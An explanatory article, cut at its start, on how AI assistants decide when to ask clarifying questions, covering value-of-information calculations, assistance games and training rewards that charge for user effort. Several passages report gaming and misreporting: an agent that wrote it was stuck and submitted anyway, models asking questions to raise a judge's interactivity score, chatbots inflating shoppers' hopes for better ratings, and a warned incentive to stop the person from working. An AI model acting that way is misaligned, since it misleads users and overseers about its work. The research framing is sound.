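| The assistant sends the letter itself, and an error takes an hour to put right | 0.6 | 60 | 1 | 0.99 |

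If the answer settles the doubt no more than a tenth of the time, the question isn't worth asking at any level of confidence. Interruptions change the threshold less than one might expect, because wrong drafts interrupt the user too. Easy correction has a larger effect. An assistant that users can correct quickly doesn't need to ask them as much, which supports Horvitz's advice to limit the harm from wrong guesses.

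For an action that nobody can undo, L has to be the time the user would give up to prevent the mistake, rather than the time needed to repair it. If that is ten hours, the assistant should ask unless it is more than 99.9% sure.

Timing can reduce c. Right after making a request, the user is still looking at the screen, but half an hour later a question interrupts something else. *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication* (Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues, 2003) describes a system that uses calendars, microphones and cameras to estimate whether a person is concentrating or talking to somebody. It passes on a message only if the value of seeing it now instead of later outweighs the disruption. The paper also describes "bounded deferral", in which a device waits for a good moment to interrupt but must deliver the message before a deadline. An agent could likewise hold back a question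 while it works on parts of the task that don't depend on the answer.

### What an answer is worth

Decision theorists define a question's value of information as the expected result of acting after hearing the answer minus the expected result of acting now. In the letter example, if p is the chance that the assistant's first guess is right, an answer that settles the doubt saves an average of 6 × (1 − p) minutes, before subtracting the time the question takes. If the guess has an even chance of being right, the answer saves 3 minutes on average, five times as long as the question takes.

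A question has no value if the answer wouldn't change what the assistant produces, even if it reduces the assistant's uncertainty about the user. For example, when a user wants help with a letter, their reason for writing it might tell the assistant a lot about them without changing a word of the letter. An assistant that always asks whatever would teach it most about the user will therefore ask too many questions.

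In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 people scenarios such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. Participants could list every drink, list only one type, or ask what the customer preferred. Uncertainty about the preference led participants to ask more often when the full list was long, but made no clear difference when it was short and easy to recite.

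In a second experiment, about 120 people rated how likely they would be to ask before carrying out a request, such as fetching a pot from one of several cabinets. Ratings for asking rose by about 20 points out of 100 when there were two possible actions instead of one, but didn't rise further with three. Making mistakes more serious, for instance by having the participant imagine breaking down a door with a sledgehammer, added only about 4 points. People therefore respond to the stakes, but less strongly than to whether there is any doubt. The scenarios were imaginary, though, so participants faced no real consequences for choosing wrong.

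### Sharing a goal that only one side knows

Horvitz's calculation covers one decision at a time. An assistance game covers the complete interaction. It has two players, a person and an assistant, who receive the same reward. The reward depends on a goal that the person knows and the assistant doesn't. If θ stands for the goal, both try to maximise:

expected total of R(situation, person's action, assistant's action; θ)

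The assistant has a reason to learn about θ, because it can't earn much reward while it is mistaken about what the person wants. It can learn from both the person's answers and their actions. The reward depends on the goal itself, so the assistant gains nothing from a result that only looks right to a rater.

Human effort fits easily into this framework. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies it to conversations, using a reward of the same form as the whole-conversation reward. The cost includes reading questions, writing answers and dealing with wrong actions. The new part is that the assistant has to estimate the value of the result while it is still unsure of the goal.

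A program has to plan for every goal the person might have and predict how the person will react to each action, which is difficult. Until recently, researchers could solve such games only when there were a handful of possible goals.

### AssistanceZero: help with building a house

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) solved a much larger assistance game, based on the building game Minecraft. An assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the person's plan, which is one of more than 10^400 possible plans. Both players gain a point when either correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point when either makes a mistake.

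With a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the assistant learned to build almost nothing because most of its early attempts were wrong. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a search program uses these predictions to compare possible actions. The method extends AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go.

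Training also required a simulated person, so Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions and tested eight models of human behaviour. Models designed only to reach the goal built much faster than real people and predicted people's actions badly. The most useful models combined imitation of the recordings with planning.

| Builder and assistant | Actions by the simulated person | Share of the house completed |
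|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 245 | 90.0% |
| Assistant trained to imitate an expert | 241 | 90.4% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 92.6% |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated person 66 actions, or 27%, and built about a quarter of the house itself. In a later test, 16 real people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with an expert human helper, in random order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human.

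The assistant treated corrections as answers and never asked anything in words. When it had built the walls too high and the person removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks. A correction can therefore be as informative as a reply and take only one click, if the mistake is easy to see.

Despite these savings, the reward doesn't subtract the person's effort. A correct block earns a point no matter who places it, and the person does less because the assistant does more. The study counted blocks placed and removed, which leaves out looking around, moving and checking the assistant's work.

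Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous because an assistant might prevent the person from building so that it can do more itself. A penalty on human actions alone might create a similar incentive, since the easiest way to reduce someone's effort is to leave them nothing to do.

### Language models that calculate before they ask

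Two recent methods have a language model estimate the value of a question during the conversation, without extra training. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. For each question it could ask, it predicts the possible answers, revises the probabilities for each answer, and estimates how much the question would improve its final choice. It asks the question with the largest expected improvement if that improvement exceeds a fixed penalty per question.

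Dong and colleagues compared this with a common alternative, in which an assistant keeps asking until its confidence passes a set level. They used a guessing game in which a correct animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the results were:

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative | What the best alternative did |
|---|---|---|---|
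| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Asked 5 questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Asked until 50% confident |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Never asked |

The best confidence threshold for asking changed with the cost of a question, so an assistant that uses one threshold for every task will ask too much in some and too little in others. But the calculation did worse than never asking when that cost was highest. With accurate estimates, the model would have asked only when it expected to gain, and should not have done worse on average than never asking, so it probably overestimated the value of the answers.

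Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method, REVOIR, also accounts for what happens if the assistant acts and the user corrects it. In one test, an assistant planned cooking tasks for a simulated user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users, while a model trained to ask satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did better than an assistant that always asked.

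In another test on ambiguous factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let simulated users correct a wrong answer. REVOIR then asked fewer questions, and it needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods. Giving an ordinary reasoning model more time to think didn't help it decide when to ask. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions above low reasoning effort, apparently because it spent the time improving its answer.

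### Who sets the numbers?

In both methods, someone still has to choose the costs. REVOIR's main setting for the factual test assigned no cost to questions of up to 100 words or answers of up to 50, so the question and answer in the letter example would have added nothing to the total. Dong and colleagues assign the same cost to every question, regardless of its length or timing, and acknowledge that real mental effort is more complicated.

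LookOut's designers could write down utilities by hand because the program had one job. An open-ended assistant may have to write a poem, delete a folder and book a flight, so it has to estimate how good each result would be for each thing the user might mean. REVOIR leaves this estimate to the same language model that supplies the probabilities. If the model misunderstands the task, the utilities and probabilities may both be wrong in the same direction.

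The most transferable idea is the direction in which a threshold should move. Even without exact utilities, it is clear that an assistant should be surer before deleting files than before suggesting a title. Developers could set a default threshold for each type of action and let users change it, as LookOut did. A rule such as "always ask before sending" also has the advantage of not depending on the assistant's confidence.

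In other cases, the assistant's confidence matters a great deal. An assistant is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Suppose one reports 95% confidence in its first draft of the letter but is right only 70% of the time. It will draft without asking, and the user will spend 3.8 minutes on average instead of 2.6. If the assistant sends the letter itself, and each mistake takes an hour to fix, the threshold for sending without asking is 99%, so at 95% it would still ask. But if it reports 99.5% confidence and is right only 70% of the time, it will send the letter without asking. Fixing mistakes will then take 18 minutes on average, while asking would have taken 0.6 minutes.

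Overconfidence therefore does more harm here than excessive doubt, which leads to at most one unnecessary question. The high thresholds are also the hardest to check, because telling 99% reliability from 95% takes hundreds of similar cases, and few users will provide that many. Dong and colleagues found that their models were reasonably calibrated when guessing animals but less so when diagnosing patients, where mistakes matter more.

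### Recognising doubt and acting on it

A model that can recognise an ambiguous question won't necessarily ask the user to clarify it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the question to answer, no model asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Models asked even less often when they were also given relevant documents.

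The models were old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and many also labelled clear questions as ambiguous, so their labels weren't a reliable signal. Not every ambiguous question is worth clarifying, either. A user who gets the wrong Annie loses a few seconds, and an assistant could name all three actresses in one line. The ambiguity matters more when the assistant is about to write a long report on the wrong film.

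Another way to detect doubt is to compare the answers of several models. *CLAIM* (2026) uses the observation that different models tend to give similar answers to a clear request and different answers to a vague one. This avoids relying on one model's confidence in its own answer. But it will miss cases where all the models make the same wrong assumption, and models may also give different answers to a question that is clear but difficult.

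For agents, the need for a question often becomes apparent only after work has begun. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, blurred or contradicted three to five necessary facts in each. An agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only if the question concerned one of these gaps. The researchers measured two things:

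precision = relevant questions / all questions

recall = gaps resolved / all gaps

Ask-F1 combines precision (the share of questions that are relevant) and recall (the share of gaps resolved) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). An agent that resolves 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, scores 14.5%. This discourages indiscriminate asking, but it counts all irrelevant questions as equally burdensome and all gaps as equally important.

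With complete information, the four models in the original test solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When information was missing and they had to notice this themselves, they solved 5% to 39%. GPT models usually didn't notice that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 often did, but in 45% of one class of failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

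Newer models do much better. On the early December 2026 leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3, compared with 38.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9.7 for GPT 5.4. The best agents can now identify most of the questions they need to ask, at least when they are told in their instructions that a colleague is available and when that colleague always replies at once.

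How readily an agent asks questions also depends on the software and instructions around the model. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) told coding agents that they would fail unless they asked about missing information, and forbade them to infer it from existing code. The success rate of OpenAI's Codex, running GPT 5.5, rose from 7% to 53%, and its questions per attempt rose from 0.5 to 4.7. With the same instructions, Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, reached only 12%. Every task in the benchmark requires a question, so the test couldn't show how often the stricter instructions would make an agent bother users whose requests were already clear.

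## How can a response be rewarded for the conversation it leads to?

Estimating the value of a question during a conversation takes extra computation every time. Developers can instead train an assistant to tend to ask questions when they are worthwhile. The smallest change to ordinary training is to keep comparing two responses but show the judge the conversation that follows each one.

### Judging a question by the answers it leads to

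Zhang and colleagues suspected that annotators favour presumptuous answers because they see only one message, so the researchers let each conversation run for one more exchange before judging it. They used short factual questions from Google searches, each answered by several annotators. When annotators had understood a question differently, each answer could represent a user who meant something different.

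For every question, a model proposed six clarifying questions and one direct answer. Simulated users, each with a particular answer in mind, replied to each clarifying question, and the model then gave each user a final answer. A response's score was the share of users who got the answer they expected. If a clarifying question and a direct answer tied, the direct answer ranked higher.

Suppose three users ask "Who played Annie?", each with a different film in mind. A direct answer can satisfy only one of them, so it scores 1/3. Asking which year the film came out scores 1 if the model then names the right actress for all three. If all three users mean the same film and the model knows the actress, both responses score 1 and the direct answer is preferred. The user's effort counts only in breaking such ties, so a clarifying question is preferred even if it satisfies only slightly more users,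 as though the cost weight were barely above zero.

Zhang and colleagues trained three small models on these labels with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely without training a separate reward model. For comparison, they ranked the same clarifying questions with an ordinary reward model that other researchers had trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single responses. The scores below, out of 100, measure how well the final answers matched what users expected.

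| Model's behaviour | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on examples only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, questions ranked by the ordinary reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, questions ranked by the final answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on the final answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

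Ranking questions by their results gave scores 4 to 6 points higher than ranking them with the ordinary reward model. But the simulated users may have made asking look more useful than it is. Llama 2's score also rose on questions with only one correct answer, from 25.4 to 38.3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarification can help a model even when nothing is ambiguous. Another possible explanation is that the simulated user, unlike most people who ask a factual question, knew the answer and gave hints, although the researchers discarded replies that contained the answer itself.

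The models learned what to ask better than they learned when to ask. The version of Llama 2 that could choose between asking and answering directly agreed with human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices made at the same rate. It was somewhat better at identifying the questions it could safely answer directly (61.9% versus 55.4%).

### Ratings given in hindsight

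A judge who sees the end of a conversation may still not know whether the advice was good. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) lets the judge see what happened afterwards. In its main example, a simulated shopper needs a product with a certain feature, such as 8K resolution, and has to rely on a chatbot for the specifications. After they talk, the shopper decides what to buy. A language model then simulates whether the purchase meets the requirement, and the shopper rates the service only after seeing the result.

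The chatbot can earn a better immediate rating by raising the shopper's hopes, but that doesn't change whether the product has the feature. Liang and colleagues tested the method on 200 people, assigning each to a chatbot trained on either immediate ratings or ratings in hindsight.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
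| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot. The study didn't measure the shoppers' effort, but hindsight could still help account for effort that comes later, such as the hour a user spends correcting a letter that seemed fine when the conversation ended.

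### CollabLLM: trying out the next few turns

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, extended the idea to longer conversations and included the user's effort in the score. To judge a response, they let a simulated user reply to it and the assistant continue for a few more turns. They do this three times, score each of the resulting conversations and take the average:

reward of a response = average score of the conversations that follow it

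They call the number of further turns the window. The letter example shows why the window matters. The table gives the scores of the two opening messages at a cost weight of 0.05 per minute.

| Further turns in the window | A drafts immediately | B asks a question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.005 |
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.87 |

With no further turns, neither user has the right letter, so both messages score the same on success. After one further turn, the benefit of B's question shows, but B's lead is too large because A hasn't had time to recover. Two further turns are enough to give both conversations their true scores.

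Wu and colleagues compared windows of zero to three simulated turns on a writing task. Longer windows generally led to better documents, fewer tokens and more engaging conversations. They chose two turns because longer simulations take more computation. Even with a two-turn window, comparing two candidate responses can take twelve simulated turns if each response gets three continuations.

The score for a conversation has three parts:

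R = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

The task score measures the final result. λ is the penalty for each token the user reads or writes. A language model judges interactivity on a scale from 0 to 1. The total penalty can't exceed 1, so a very long conversation can't overwhelm the other two parts.

The penalty per token, λ, is 0.0001 for writing tasks and 0.0005 for coding and maths, so the penalties for a thousand tokens are 0.1 and 0.5 respectively. If each token were a word and the user read 240 words a minute, these penalties would equal 0.024 and 0.12 per minute. The weight of 0.05 used for the letter lies between them. The formula penalises typed and read words equally, although typing a word takes about six times as long as reading it.

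The cap also means that once a coding or maths conversation reaches 2,000 tokens, further rambling doesn't increase the penalty. In complete maths conversations, the assistant's messages alone averaged more than that with every model tested.

### Results on three tasks

Wu and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B and used GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user. They told it to begin with vague requests, make occasional mistakes and avoid unnecessary effort. In the writing task, the goal was a document close to an existing article, and they used BLEU to measure how many word sequences the document shared with the article. For coding, they ran tests on the final program, and for maths, a language model checked the final answer.

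The table compares the original model, the same model with instructions to be proactive and ask questions, and the DPO-trained version that did best overall. That version kept producing new conversations during training.

| Task and measure | Original | With instructions | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing: BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Writing: assistant tokens | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 |
| Writing: interactivity | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
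| Coding: tests passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Coding: assistant tokens | 1,590 | 1,510 | 1,310 |
| Coding: interactivity | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Maths: problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Maths: assistant tokens | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |
| Maths: interactivity | 44.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 |

The trained model did better than the instructed model on every measure. Wu and colleagues report that its task performance was 18.5% better, averaged over the three tasks, but this is a relative figure, and the differences in points are small. In maths, the trained model solved 33 of 200 problems and the instructed model solved 25, a gap that could be due to chance.

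The model was also small and weak at these tasks, so the results don't show how much a stronger one would gain. Some of the improvement may come from imitating GPT-4o, which wrote the assistant's side of the conversations used in the early stages of training.

### When the more helpful response is worse

One coding conversation shows why the judge needs to see later turns. A user asked for a function that splits a text file into words with NLTK, a Python library for processing language. The original model immediately wrote one that also lowercased the text and removed punctuation and common words, none of which the user had requested. The trained model first asked which splitting method the user wanted and how to handle errors.

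Wu and colleagues scored both responses with several kinds of reward. A language model judging helpfulness rated the finished code higher because it looked more complete. A reward for correct code alone gave both responses zero, since one was wrong and the other contained no code. Adding efficiency and interactivity to the reward put the question slightly ahead, but it scored clearly higher only when the reward included later turns. In the full conversations, the user corrected the assumptions of the model that wrote code immediately and still ended up with a faulty program, while the program from the model that asked a question first passed every test.

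Wu and colleagues chose this example, but it matches their comparison of windows, in which a reward with all three parts but no future turns did worse than one that included future turns.

### How much does the interactivity score contribute?

CollabLLM's reward includes an interactivity term, which the whole-conversation reward used for the letter does not. Raising the interactivity score from 0 to 1 adds as much reward as solving the task or, in the writing task, sparing the user 10,000 tokens.

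On the writing task, the trained model scored 0.018 higher than the instructed model in BLEU (on a scale from 0 to 1) and 0.30 higher in interactivity. It also used 180 fewer tokens, which added another 0.018 to the reward. If the judge in training scored like the judge in the test, interactivity accounted for about nine-tenths of the improvement in reward.

The judge's instructions describe a highly interactive assistant as one that "asks all relevant questions". The model may therefore ask more questions partly because asking raises the judge's score, whether or not the questions save the user work.

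Wu and colleagues tested the coding version on questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. This version asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% for the original model. But it answered only 72.3% of the clear ones directly, down from 90.4%.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how often requests are ambiguous and how much time a mistake wastes. Suppose 10 of 100 requests are ambiguous. The trained model asks about 4 more useful questions and 16 more unnecessary ones. With the times from the letter example, each useful question saves 5.4 minutes and each unnecessary one wastes 0.6, so users save about 20 minutes and lose about 10. For a quick question about a story, where a wrong answer wastes only seconds, the extra questions would probably waste time overall.

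### CollabLLM with 201 people

In an online study, 201 paid participants wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, without knowing which. Satisfaction rose by 17.6% with CollabLLM. Participants spent 10.4% less time with it than with the original model, and 15.6% less than with the instructed model, which often asked unnecessary questions. Conversations averaged 28 minutes including breaks, so CollabLLM saved roughly three minutes compared with the original model.

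More people also rated their document at least 9 out of 10 with CollabLLM (56.9%) than with the original model (39.3%). One participant praised CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of", though another had to repeat information.

This is stronger evidence than the simulations because real people read the messages and typed the replies. But participants had to complete at least eight exchanges, so the study could show whether the exchanges went faster, but not whether good questions from the assistant would let people stop after three. Participants also chose their topics from a list and received a fixed payment, so they may have cared less about the result than people writing for themselves.

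### Comparing complete conversations

CollabLLM looks ahead from each response separately. Developers can also let the assistant finish several conversations about the same request, then train it to behave more as it did in the better ones. A common way to do this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems.

A reinforcement learning algorithm needs to know whether a reward is better or worse than expected. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model to predict this, often one as large as the assistant itself. GRPO instead uses the average of several attempts at the same task:

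advantage = (reward of this attempt − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative. For example, an assistant might have four conversations about the letter. Two begin with a good question, one needs a single correction, and one needs two corrections.

| Conversation | Reward | Advantage |
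|---|---|---|
| Question, then the right letter | 0.87 | +0.76 |
| Question, then the right letter | 0.87 | +0.76 |
| Wrong draft, one correction | 0.75 | −0.18 |
| Wrong draft, two corrections | 0.60 | −1.35 |

All four conversations succeeded, but the assistant becomes less likely to repeat the two that took more work. If the reward measured only success, all four advantages would be zero and the assistant would learn nothing from the group.

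In the basic version, every token the assistant wrote in a conversation gets the same advantage. Training therefore makes a good question in a bad conversation less likely, along with the rest of the assistant's text, unless the developer finds a way to divide the reward among turns.

### Predicting the user's reply

*Collaborative Theory of Mind*, by Zeng and colleagues, combines GRPO with an assistant that anticipates how the user will react. In each turn, the assistant writes a short plan and either asks a question, works on a draft, or submits the last draft it showed.

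Before showing the user a draft, the assistant predicts how the user would reply to it. A simple program checks the predicted reply for signs of dissatisfaction, such as a question mark or the word "wrong". If the program finds any, the assistant revises the draft, up to three times.

Zeng and colleagues train the predictions by showing the discarded drafts to the simulated user after the conversation and recording its replies. The assistant is then trained to predict those replies as well as to increase its reward. For coding, this raised the word overlap between predicted and actual replies from 14.0 to 43.8 out of 100, while training on the reward alone didn't improve it.

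The reward charges for what the user sees and writes, while hidden drafts are free:

effort = 0.5 × (user turns / maximum turns) + 0.1 × (user tokens / user limit) + 0.4 × (assistant tokens / assistant limit)

R = task score − 0.01 × effort

Neither token ratio can exceed 1, so effort stays between 0 and 1. In the writing task, the limits are 6 turns, 2,000 user tokens and 900 assistant tokens. If we count words as tokens and ignore the length of the opening request, the effort for the letter is 0.65 with assistant A and 0.39 with assistant B. This difference changes the reward by only 0.0026.

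These limits make each assistant token cost nearly nine times as much as a user token, even though typing is much slower than reading. The charge per turn partly makes up for this, since every reply uses a turn.

### What the effort penalty changed

Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on competition maths, coding and writing, with a larger Qwen model simulating the user. The table gives task scores out of 100, with the average number of assistant turns in brackets. The maths score is the share of problems solved, the coding score is the share of tests passed, and the writing score measures word overlap with a reference article.

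| Assistant | Maths | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 69.1 (1.2) | 34.0 (1.7) | 13.7 (1.0) |
| Ordinary GRPO, same reward | 74.1 (2.2) | 48.9 (2.0) | 17.9 (1.0) |
| Full method | 79.6 (1.8) | 51.1 (3.6) | 19.1 (4.9) |
| No effort penalty | 82.2 (1.7) | 54.4 (4.0) | 19.2 (6.0) |
| No training on user replies | 77.8 (1.7) | 47.0 (3.8) | 18.0 (5.7) |

The full method had higher task scores than ordinary GRPO on all three tasks, though the difference in coding was smaller than the standard error. Removing the effort penalty raised the scores further but made conversations longer, with the assistant showing the user 61% more text in maths, 15% more in coding and 45% more in writing, where every conversation reached the six-turn limit.

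For maths, the penalty saved the user about 330 tokens of reading, or 1.4 minutes at 240 words a minute, and lowered the success rate by 2.5 percentage points. This helps the user only if they value a solved problem at less than about 54 minutes of their time. The estimate is rough because the standard error of each success rate is about 1.6 points.

With the effort penalty in place, training the assistant to predict the user's replies cut the number of replies the user had to write by 8% in coding and 17% in writing, and task scores rose.

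Questions made up 33% of the assistant's actions in writing, 3% in coding and none in maths. When Zeng and colleagues added a training term that kept all three actions in use, the assistant asked more and its scores fell by 7.1 points in maths, 2.1 in coding and 0.3 in writing. The maths problems already included the information needed to solve them, so the assistant had little to ask. In coding, the simulated user described what was wrong with a draft, which gave the assistant another way to learn what the user wanted. Real users may be less willing to review a faulty program than to answer one question.

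### Short conversations that end too early

In both coding and writing, assistants trained with ordinary GRPO submitted their first draft as final before the user could point out a problem. Zeng and colleagues call this "collapsed interaction" and leave these assistants out of their comparison of user effort. Counting only turns would make ordinary GRPO look like the most efficient trained method in both tasks, with writing conversations that last a single turn.

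In coding, the short conversations ended without improving faulty programs. When the first program failed at least one test, the average score with ordinary GRPO stayed at 30.0. With the full method, it reached 38.4 one turn later and 46.2 by the end. A real user left with a faulty program would have to repair it alone or start a new conversation, and the turn count doesn't include that extra work.

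The case for longer conversations is weaker in writing tasks, where going from one turn to almost five raised the score by only 1.2 points. Longer conversations still earn the higher reward at the chosen cost weight of 0.01, but by the averages in the table, ordinary GRPO would earn more at any weight above about 0.02. Neither weight is clearly right, because word overlap is a poor measure of whether the user likes the document.

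### How a small weight can push hard

Even a weight of 0.01, which can lower the reward by at most one percentage point, could make the assistant sacrifice success. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so when the rewards are almost equal, it magnifies the small differences between them.

Suppose two conversations both succeed, one with an effort of 0.2 and the other with 0.6. Their rewards are 0.998 and 0.994, which each differ from the average by 0.002. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.0028 gives advantages of +0.71 and −0.71. A success and a failure with equal effort would also get +0.71 and −0.71.

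| Group | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Two successes, efforts 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.998, 0.994 | +0.71, −0.71 |
| One success and one failure, effort 0.4 each | 0.996, −0.004 | +0.71, −0.71 |
| Two failures, efforts 0.2 and 0.6 | −0.002, −0.006 | +0.71, −0.71 |
| Three successes, efforts 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and one failure, effort 0.4 | 0.998, 0.996, 0.994, −0.004 | +0.504, +0.500, +0.496, −1.500 |

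*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that a group of two keeps only the sign of the difference. Cutting the weight from 0.01 to 0.001 would therefore change almost nothing in the first and third rows.

Larger groups behave differently when they contain both successes and failures. In the last row, the reward depends almost entirely on success rather than effort. But when every attempt succeeds, the attempts can be compared only on effort. Zeng and colleagues use groups of four, so if each attempt had an independent 80% chance of success, about 41% of groups would contain only successes. When every attempt fails, the same arithmetic rewards the assistant for failing with less effort.

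The effect might explain an odd result in Zeng and colleagues' study. The penalty can subtract at most one point, but the assistant trained with it scored 2.5 points lower in maths and 3.4 lower in coding than the assistant trained without it. It therefore did worse even by the reward it was trained on. The differences could also be due to chance, since they are barely larger than the standard errors. Among the versions without prediction training, the penalty had no consistent effect on task scores.

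Experiments with other rewards suggest that the problem is real. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved quality and variety when a reward model gave noisy, finely graded scores. The division made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) also found the division harmless for rewards of 0 or 1. But when the reward is averaged over 40 people, the division can give one person's vote as much influence as all 40 together.

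Without the division, the advantages are ±0.5 for a success and a failure but only ±0.002 for the two successes in the first row. Effort then affects training only as much as the cost weight implies. However, training updates also vary more from one batch to the next, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026). A developer could also divide by the standard deviation of a whole batch of tasks, which a single group of nearly equal scores can't make small.

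### Charging for questions that are hard to answer

Counting turns or tokens doesn't measure how much work a question creates for the user. "Which version are you using?" is short, but the user may have to search for the answer. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) bases its penalty for a question on how hard the question is to answer.

They took precise requests for software repairs and online research and rewrote them as vague ones. For software, this reduced the average request from 194 words to 11. A simulated user kept the precise version and sorted the agent's questions into three levels:

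| Effort | What the user has to do | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Answer from the precise request | +0.05 if all questions are at this level |
| Medium | Think about it, then say "I don't know" | −0.1 per question |
| High | Do extra work, such as reading code | −0.5 per question |

The rest of the reward depends on success and on whether the agent followed the user's stated preferences, such as asking only one question at a time. The penalty for two high-effort questions cancels the reward for a complete success. At the letter's cost weight of 0.05 per minute, one such question lowers the reward as much as ten minutes of the user's time.

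In a preliminary test without the penalty or the bonus, the agent asked 4.65 questions per session, and 51% of them were good. With the penalty, it asked 0.81, and 90% were good. The penalty almost eliminated bad questions, but it also reduced the number of good ones from 2.39 to 0.72 per session. Adding the small bonus raised the number of good questions to 1.02.

The penalty didn't hurt performance on the main software task, finding the parts of a program that needed changing. The agent scored 56.3 out of 100 with the full reward and 53.4 without the part about questions. It also learned to ask at least one question in every session with a vague software request, but few when the request was precise.

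Sun and colleagues' evaluation also counts a session as high effort if the agent gets a vague task wrong without having asked anything, because the user has to find and fix the mistake. This prevents an agent from earning a low-effort score by submitting a wrong first guess instead of asking questions.

They then asked 33 people with programming experience to work on software problems with one of three agents. On a five-point scale, the trained agent scored 3.75 overall, the model it started from scored 3.45 and GPT-5 scored 3.79. The trained agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, and people thought the number of questions was about right in 79%. It solved 71% of the problems and the original model solved 70%, so its better ratings probably came from the way it worked with people.

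With real people, though, the trained agent asked more questions than the other two, both easy and high-effort. High-effort questions had stayed negligible in simulation, where the simulated user could look up answers in a precise written request. Some participants complained that the agent kept asking for details they couldn't provide.

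## Which turn deserves the credit for how a conversation ended?

A whole-conversation reward is one number for a series of decisions. An assistant may ask two questions and write three drafts, and training should make some of these choices more likely and others less. To do that, developers have to work out how much each turn contributed to the result, a problem known as credit assignment.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 recent papers on this problem, which gets harder as tasks get longer. In one experiment with software repairs, agents averaged about 64 turns per task. If a 64-turn task fails because of a mistake in turn 3, a single reward at the end penalises the other 63 turns just as much.

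### A useful question and a wasted one

Suppose assistant G asks two questions before writing the 480-word letter. The user's answer to the first supplies the missing facts. The second is about which font the user prefers, and the answer changes nothing. Each question takes the user 0.6 minutes and the letter takes 2 minutes to read, so the reward is 1 − 0.05 × 3.2 = 0.84.

With a group average of 0.70, basic GRPO's shared advantage makes both questions more likely. This error shrinks over many conversations, and training will eventually discourage the font question because it lowers the reward by 0.03 on average. Suppose rewards for the same request also vary for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Telling a difference of 0.03 from chance then takes about 800 conversations with the font question and 800 without it. Detecting the gap of 0.27 between B's conversation and A's takes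 only about 10 conversations of each kind.

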